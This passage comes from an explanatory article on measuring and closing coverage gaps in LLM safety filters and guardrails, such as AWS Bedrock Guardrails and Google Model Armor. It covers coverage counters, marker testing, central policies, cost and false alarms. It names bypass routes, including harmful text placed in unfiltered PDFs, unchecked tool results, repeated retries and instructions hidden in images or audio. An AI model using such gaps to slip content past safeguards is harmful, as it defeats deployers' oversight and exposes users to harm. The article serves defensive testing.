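Filter and model fail on the same requests:                 10%
Filter never inspects the format:              1.00 × 0.10 = 10%
```

A benchmark that tests the filter and the model separately can't distinguish the first case from the second. The two could plausibly fail on the same inputs, because many filters are built from the same kinds of models they protect, and a confusing combination of picture and text may get past both. In the third case, the filter adds nothing, and a deployer who multiplied the two published rates would underestimate the risk tenfold. An output filter could still help there, since it can check a written answer whether the question arrived as text, speech or a photo.

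It can also be unclear whether a test measured the model or a filter. Researchers test closed models such as Gemini through the provider's API, where built-in filters may cause some of the refusals they count. OpenAI's red-teamers, who look for weaknesses before release, avoided this problem with GPT-Live by testing the model without any system-level protections. Their results describe the model alone, but users get it with those protections.

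Benchmarks usually count each request once, but a person can try again. If a model answered 10 percent of harmful requests at random, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A deployed system may detect the repeated attempts and end the conversation or restrict the account, and tests that use separate questions don't measure this either.

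The mix of requests also differs. Harmful items make up all of *Omni-SafetyBench* and about 78 percent of *Omni-UBench*, while nearly all messages to a washing-machine shop are ordinary requests for help with a machine. An unsafe rate of 27 percent on a benchmark therefore doesn't mean that 27 percent of the shop's answers would be harmful. To estimate that figure, the shop would need to know how many harmful requests it receives in each format, and a filter that skips photos can't count harmful photos.

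## How can a deployer measure coverage and close the gaps?

A deployer can measure coverage by dividing the content that a filter inspected by all the content sent to the model:

```
coverage = content the filter inspected / all content sent to the model
```

For output, the total is everything the model produced. If the system rejects a file without inspecting it, the file counts in neither number because the model never receives it. The deployer has to calculate the ratio separately for each modality, field and route, since coverage can differ between them.

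### Amazon's counters

Amazon's guardrails can report part of this ratio for each request. In an example from AWS, a developer sends a model two sentences about music but marks only one of them for checking:

```
Marked request:        "Create a playlist of heavy metal songs."   39 characters
Unmarked instruction:  "Only answer with a list of songs."         33 characters
Coverage:              39 / (39 + 33) = 39 / 72 ≈ 54%
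```

The trace, an optional record of what the guardrail did, lists 39 of 72 characters as "guarded", or 54 percent. The gap was harmless here because the guardrail caught the request and the developer had written the unchecked sentence. The same coverage would be a concern if a customer had written those 33 characters.

A similar counter for images, described in AWS's *GuardrailImageCoverage*, gives the number of guarded images and the total number in the request. AWS doesn't document what Bedrock does with a WebP image, but this counter could help developers find out. A developer could send one PNG and one WebP image in the same message. If the model describes both and the counter shows one guarded image out of two, the WebP image went through unchecked.

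AWS's *GuardrailCoverage* counts only text characters and images, so a PDF or a video has no counter of its own. The 72-character example doesn't show whether the text total includes tool results. If the total excludes them, a request could show 100 percent coverage even though the guardrail skipped a long web page that a tool returned. The image counter counts whole images, so a photographed contract presumably counts as guarded even if the filter evaluated only its first 100 words.

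A deployer can build a more complete counter without any vendor's help. The application gives each content block an ID when the block arrives. The code that calls the filter logs the IDs it submits, and the code that calls the model logs the IDs it sends. Any ID that appears only in the model's log belongs to a block that no filter received. This works for text, photos, PDFs and tool results, but not for content that the provider adds on its own servers, such as the results of a built-in web search. A matching ID shows that the filter received a block, but not how much of it the filter read.

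### What an average hides

Suppose the shop's chat receives 9,000 typed messages, 700 photos and 300 PDF receipts in a day, and its filter checks everything except the PDFs:

| Content | Items | Inspected | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | 9,000 | 9,000 | 100% |
| Photos | 700 | 700 | 100% |
| PDFs | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,700 | 97% |

Although overall coverage is 97 percent, the filter does not inspect PDFs, so anyone can bypass it by putting harmful text in one. The percentage also depends on whether the deployer counts inputs or characters. If 9,000 typed messages have 100 characters each and 300 receipts have 3,000 each, both groups total 900,000 characters, and the filter has inspected only half of the text.

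Classifiers would still make errors even with full coverage in every row. If a filter inspected every photo and recognised 88 percent of the harmful ones, the best case that AWS advertises, 12 of every 100 harmful photos would still reach the model.

### A coverage matrix

A table with a cell for each combination of content, field and route makes the gaps visible. Suppose the shop runs its chat on its website and in a phone app, each with its own gateway. Customers can send text, images and PDFs, and tools can return the same three. The matrix might look like this:

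| | Website, customer's message | Website, tool result | App, customer's message | App, tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | Checked | Unchecked | Checked | Checked |
| **Image** | Checked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Rejected |
| **PDF** | Rejected | Unchecked | Unchecked | Rejected |

The five unchecked cells are coverage gaps. The three rejected cells are not, although rejecting customers' PDFs on the website inconveniences people who want to upload a receipt. Every cell should start as "unchecked" and change only after a test, since documentation can be outdated or contradict itself. A larger application would also need rows for audio and video and separate columns for streamed answers and batch jobs.

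### Testing with harmless markers

The shop can test each cell with a marker, which is harmless content that its filter should catch. It could borrow AWS's music example, in which a developer sets "Heavy metal" as a denied topic and sends the request for a playlist, and the guardrail replaces the model's answer with a fixed refusal. The shop could add the same topic to a test copy of its guardrail, then put the playlist request into a typed message, a PDF and a tool result in turn.

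Each marker needs a control, meaning the same kind of file with an ordinary sentence about washing machines. Without the control, a gateway that refuses all PDFs would look like one that reads them. The shop should also ask the model what the file contains, to find out whether the model received it:

| Marker | Control | Does the model know the content? | Entry in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks it | Normal answer | Yes, for the control | Checked |
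| Error | Error | No | Rejected |
| Normal answer | Normal answer | Yes | Unchecked |
| Normal answer | Normal answer | No | No entry yet; something dropped the file |

A test can make an unchecked cell look checked. If the input filter skips a PDF, the output filter may still catch the marker when the model repeats it in its answer. Amazon's API returns the stop reason `guardrail_intervened` whether the guardrail blocked the input, blocked the output or only masked a name. The shop therefore has to look in the trace, which lists input and output assessments separately. To test the output filter on its own, AWS suggests asking for all genres of rock music. The question is allowed, but the answer is likely to mention heavy metal, a blocked topic.

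The marker also has to trigger the same kind of filter that the shop wants to test. Amazon's word filters evaluate some text that its other filters skip, so the simpler method of adding an invented code word to a word filter could lead the shop to think the violence filter checks a field when only the word filter does. Photos need a marker that the image filter should flag, such as a frame from a war film to test for violence.

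Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* describes automated tests for Google's filter, including one with a dummy credit card number. Promptfoo warns that a normal answer does not prove that the filter ran, because Google's platform can skip Model Armor when it is unavailable. It tells developers to treat partial and failed results as indeterminate, not clean. Promptfoo's tool recognises when Model Armor blocks a prompt, but it treats a blocked response as a general provider error, which never reaches the normal guardrail test. Promptfoo recommends calling Model Armor directly to test responses.

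A classifier can also miss a marker by chance, so the shop should first confirm that the filter reliably catches the marker when it is typed as text. Testing twelve cells with a marker and a control, five times each, takes 120 requests. Long files need a second marker near the end to show whether the filter stops partway through.

### Making content readable

The simplest way to close a gap is to accept only types that the filter can check. If the filter reads PNG and JPEG, the upload form can refuse other image formats. This changes a cell from "unchecked" to "rejected", but customers can no longer upload files in the refused formats. Converting files means fewer have to be refused. For example, the shop can turn a WebP photo into a PNG and give the filter and the model the same copy.

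Some requests contain only a link or a file ID. The shop's code can download the file, have the filter check it, and send the model the downloaded data instead of the link. If it passed on the link, the file could change between the check and the model's download. Downloading adds delay and makes requests larger. It also creates a security risk, because a server that opens any address a customer supplies could reach the shop's internal systems. The shop should therefore fetch files only from storage it controls.

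The shop has to convert other content to text before filtering it. A program can extract the text of a PDF, optical character recognition can do the same for a scan, and a speech recogniser can transcribe a voice message. The shop then has to decide whether to send the model the original or only the extracted text. The original may contain something that the conversion missed. With only the extracted text, the filter can inspect everything the model receives, but the model loses the layout of the receipt and the sound of the rattling machine. Sending only the text is probably the better choice for most receipts.

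Extraction also helps with photographs of long documents. If an image filter evaluates only 100 words of a 500-word page, the shop can extract all the text and submit it to the text filter as well.

Text may need normalising, which means converting unusual characters and encodings to a standard form before the check. For example, Unicode, the standard for digital text, has a single character for the joined letters "ﬁ", and a filter that looks for "refill" may miss the word if it's written with that character. Unicode's NFKC method replaces the character with the ordinary letters "fi". It also changes "5 m²" to "5 m2", so it can damage measurements and formulas. If the shop can accept that, it should send the normalised text to both the filter and the model.

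All of these conversions are imperfect, and each adds a program that can fail. When an extraction fails, the code should treat the content as unreadable and apply the deployer's rule for allowing or blocking such content. Otherwise, the filter may receive an empty text and approve it.

### Checking in the right place

The shop needs to check tool results on the website at a different point. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* suggests calling its filter before a tool runs and again after it returns a result. The shop's code must stop the agent when the filter's score is too high. According to the same page, AWS offers the filter in seven regions, including London and Sydney but not Frankfurt. The filter accepts only text, so the shop also has to reject images and PDFs in tool results. This has little effect if the warranty lookup never returns them.

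If a gateway translates requests from one format to another, the deployer should check the translated version. Checking the original as well roughly doubles the price and the delay. The deployer can reduce both by limiting the second check to the parts that the translation changed or added, but this requires a comparison program that supports both formats.

Rejecting unknown fields and block types protects against content that nobody planned for. The code keeps a list of the types it can check and searches every level of the request:

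```
known types: text, image, tool_result

check(block):
    if the block's type is not on the list: reject the request
    if the block has a field that is not on that type's list: reject the request
    for each block inside this block: check(that block)
```

The last line matters because a tool result can contain an image. This rule also causes more frequent failures, since a provider that adds a harmless field can stop the chat until someone updates the list. A test system that receives new versions first would catch most of these failures before they reach customers.

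The shop should repeat the marker tests after every change to a model, an API version, a gateway or a guardrail. Promptfoo recommends running the same labelled examples each time and recording the version of the filter's settings with each result. Running the tests weekly is also worthwhile, because vendors can change a default without the deployer doing anything, as agentgateway did with tool results.

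### Guidance from OWASP

On 4 August, OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published the 2026 edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection ranked first for the third time in a row, even though few incidents are on record. In a post about the list, Invicti, which sells security products and so has an interest in the claim, describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a "mostly undefended" route. The description does fit the support for audio and video in most of the filters compared earlier.

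OWASP gives more practical advice in its AI Exchange, an online guide. As of August 2026, OWASP's *2. Input threats* recommends several measures that bear on coverage:

- **Logs:** record the input, the preprocessing steps, the detection signals, the model version and any blocking.
- **Changes:** record updates to models, prompts and safeguards as events in their own right.
- **Structure:** reject messages between agents that do not match the expected schema before they reach an agent.
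- **Access:** enforce access control at several layers, so that one failure doesn't expose the model.

The shop could add its coverage counts to the same logs so an investigator could tell whether a filter misjudged a harmful file or never received it.

OWASP also recommends looking for anomalous input, which differs strongly from what a model normally receives. It suggests comparing meaning and word counts for text, structure for images, and sound patterns over time for audio. Such a detector could flag an unusual kind of file from a customer even if no harm classifier supports it. But OWASP warns that much anomalous input is harmless and some malicious input looks normal, so anomaly detection can supplement a harm filter but not replace one.

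### Central policies

A large company may have dozens of applications, and their developers may not all run these tests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft let administrators set minimum filters centrally, but the three systems differ in how firmly they enforce them:

| | How the minimum works | How an application can end up below it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Runs the central guardrail on every model call it covers | The administrator excludes a model or honours developers' marks |
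| Google | Requires filter templates to be at least as strict as the floor settings | A project overrides or disables the settings it inherited |
| Microsoft | Flags model deployments that fall short | The administrator grants an exception, or nobody fixes the deployment |

Amazon's version is the strictest. According to a preview version of AWS's instructions from January 2026, guardrails from the organisation, the account and the request all apply, and the most restrictive control takes precedence. A developer can therefore add protection but not remove it.

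Strict enforcement has its own risks. Embedding models, ranking models and image generators on Bedrock do not support guardrails, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. In the preview, calling an unsupported model under an enforced guardrail caused an error. Since the April 2026 release, administrators can exclude such models, which lets the calls through without a guardrail. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that one incorrect guardrail identifier, such as a mistyped one, makes every Bedrock call in the target organisation fail. An administrator also has to create the guardrail in every region where it should apply, so a team that starts using a new region could be without it.

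A Google Cloud project can go below the minimum that Google calls a floor. According to the August 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, a project's custom settings override those it inherits from the organisation, and another option disables the inherited settings. Changing floor settings requires a special permission, so a company that wants a firm minimum should give that permission to very few people.

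Microsoft offers a page where administrators can compare guardrails across deployments and spot, for example, a subscription with no content filtering. When a deployment violates a policy, someone corrects its settings. This gives teams time to adjust, but the deployment keeps running below the policy's minimum until the settings are fixed.

None of these policies can make a filter read a file type it doesn't support. A central rule can require a violence filter on every model call, but each application still has to extract the text from its PDFs, check its tool results if the guardrail skips them, and decide what to do with unreadable files. A central policy may also cover only some endpoints. Microsoft's Purview service, which applies a company's data rules to prompts and responses, enforces its data security policies only on the `/chat/completions` endpoint and only when the user signs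 in through Microsoft's identity service. Other interactions still appear in audit records.

### Delay and price

More checks make answers slower. In AWS's heavy metal example, the guardrail took 240 of the total 721 milliseconds, and the model did not run. At that speed, checking the question, the tool call, the tool result and the answer one after another would add almost a second, which is tolerable in a typed chat but noticeable on a voice call. The 240 milliseconds come from one sample with one type of check, so the shop should measure its own delay. Amazon reports this delay along with coverage, according to AWS's *GuardrailInvocationMetrics*.

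The shop can hide part of the delay by checking a question while the model works on it and holding back the answer until the check finishes. If the filter is faster than the model, the customer waits no longer than before. This doesn't work for tool calls that change something, such as a refund, because the check has to finish before the tool runs.

Price is a weaker objection than it used to be. In December 2024, Amazon cut the price of its text content filters by 80 percent to $0.15 per 1,000 text units (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* listed the same price in August 2026, along with $0.00075 per image. A text unit holds up to 1,000 characters, so a 5,600-character receipt counts as six units and the 27-character warranty record counts as one.

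Suppose the shop's chat handles 300,000 short messages and as many short answers a month, along with 100,000 tool results and 30,000 photos. The monthly cost would be:

```
Messages and answers:  600,000 × $0.15 / 1,000            = $90.00
Photos:                 30,000 × $0.00075                 = $22.50
Tool results:          100,000 × ($0.07 + $0.08) / 1,000  = $15.00
```

The two prices for tool results cover the harm check and the prompt-attack check in `InvokeGuardrailChecks`. Closing both gaps would raise the shop's bill from $90.00 to $127.50, which is a small amount for a business of that size. Developers' time and transcription or text extraction would probably cost more.

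Filtering an agent's text can cost much more if the filter rechecks the whole conversation at every step. For the earlier agent with 50 tool calls, at $0.15 per 1,000 units, checking each piece of text once costs about 1.6 cents per run, and checking everything in every request costs about 41 cents. At 10,000 runs a month, the totals are $156 and $4,131. Central policies can also multiply the bill, because AWS charges for each enforced guardrail. If the organisation, the account and the request each had a guardrail with the same text filter, the shop would pay $270 instead of $90 to filter its messages and answers.

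### False alarms and privacy

False alarms may be the most serious objection for an ordinary shop. If one photo in 1,000 is harmful, about 30 of the 30,000 are. A filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless photos would turn away about 300 customers to stop at most 30 harmful photos. False alarms also add up when several checks run on the same exchange. If four independent checks each wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless exchanges, together they would flag almost 4 percent.

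The shop can reduce false alarms by measuring before it blocks. OWASP advises testing an anomaly detector on normal use and setting the threshold where the rate of false alarms is still acceptable. The same method suits a harm filter. Promptfoo includes harmless questions in its tests, such as one about the side effects of common pain medications. The shop could run a new image check in logging mode for a few weeks and look at what it flags. It could then block only images with high scores and send uncertain cases to an employee. Leaving photos unchecked would also avoid false alarms, but it would let every harmful photo through.

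Privacy is harder to quantify. A receipt may contain a name, an address and part of a card number, and sending it to a separate filter company gives one more organisation access to these details. If the shop uses a filter from the company that already runs its model, no new company receives the file. The shop could also run text extraction and simple pattern checks on its own servers.

Logs can expose sensitive data even when a filter masks it. AWS warns that when a guardrail masks a name or an email address, the trace still contains the original, and advises developers to treat the trace as sensitive data. Google's floor settings include an option that logs all prompts and responses. OWASP notes that privacy law may limit how long a company can keep such logs, and suggests logging hashes or summaries of tool-call arguments instead of the full arguments.

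Measuring coverage requires much less data than investigating an incident. For each block, the shop needs to record only the type, the route, an ID and whether the filter inspected it. It can keep counts from these records for years and delete the receipts after a few days.
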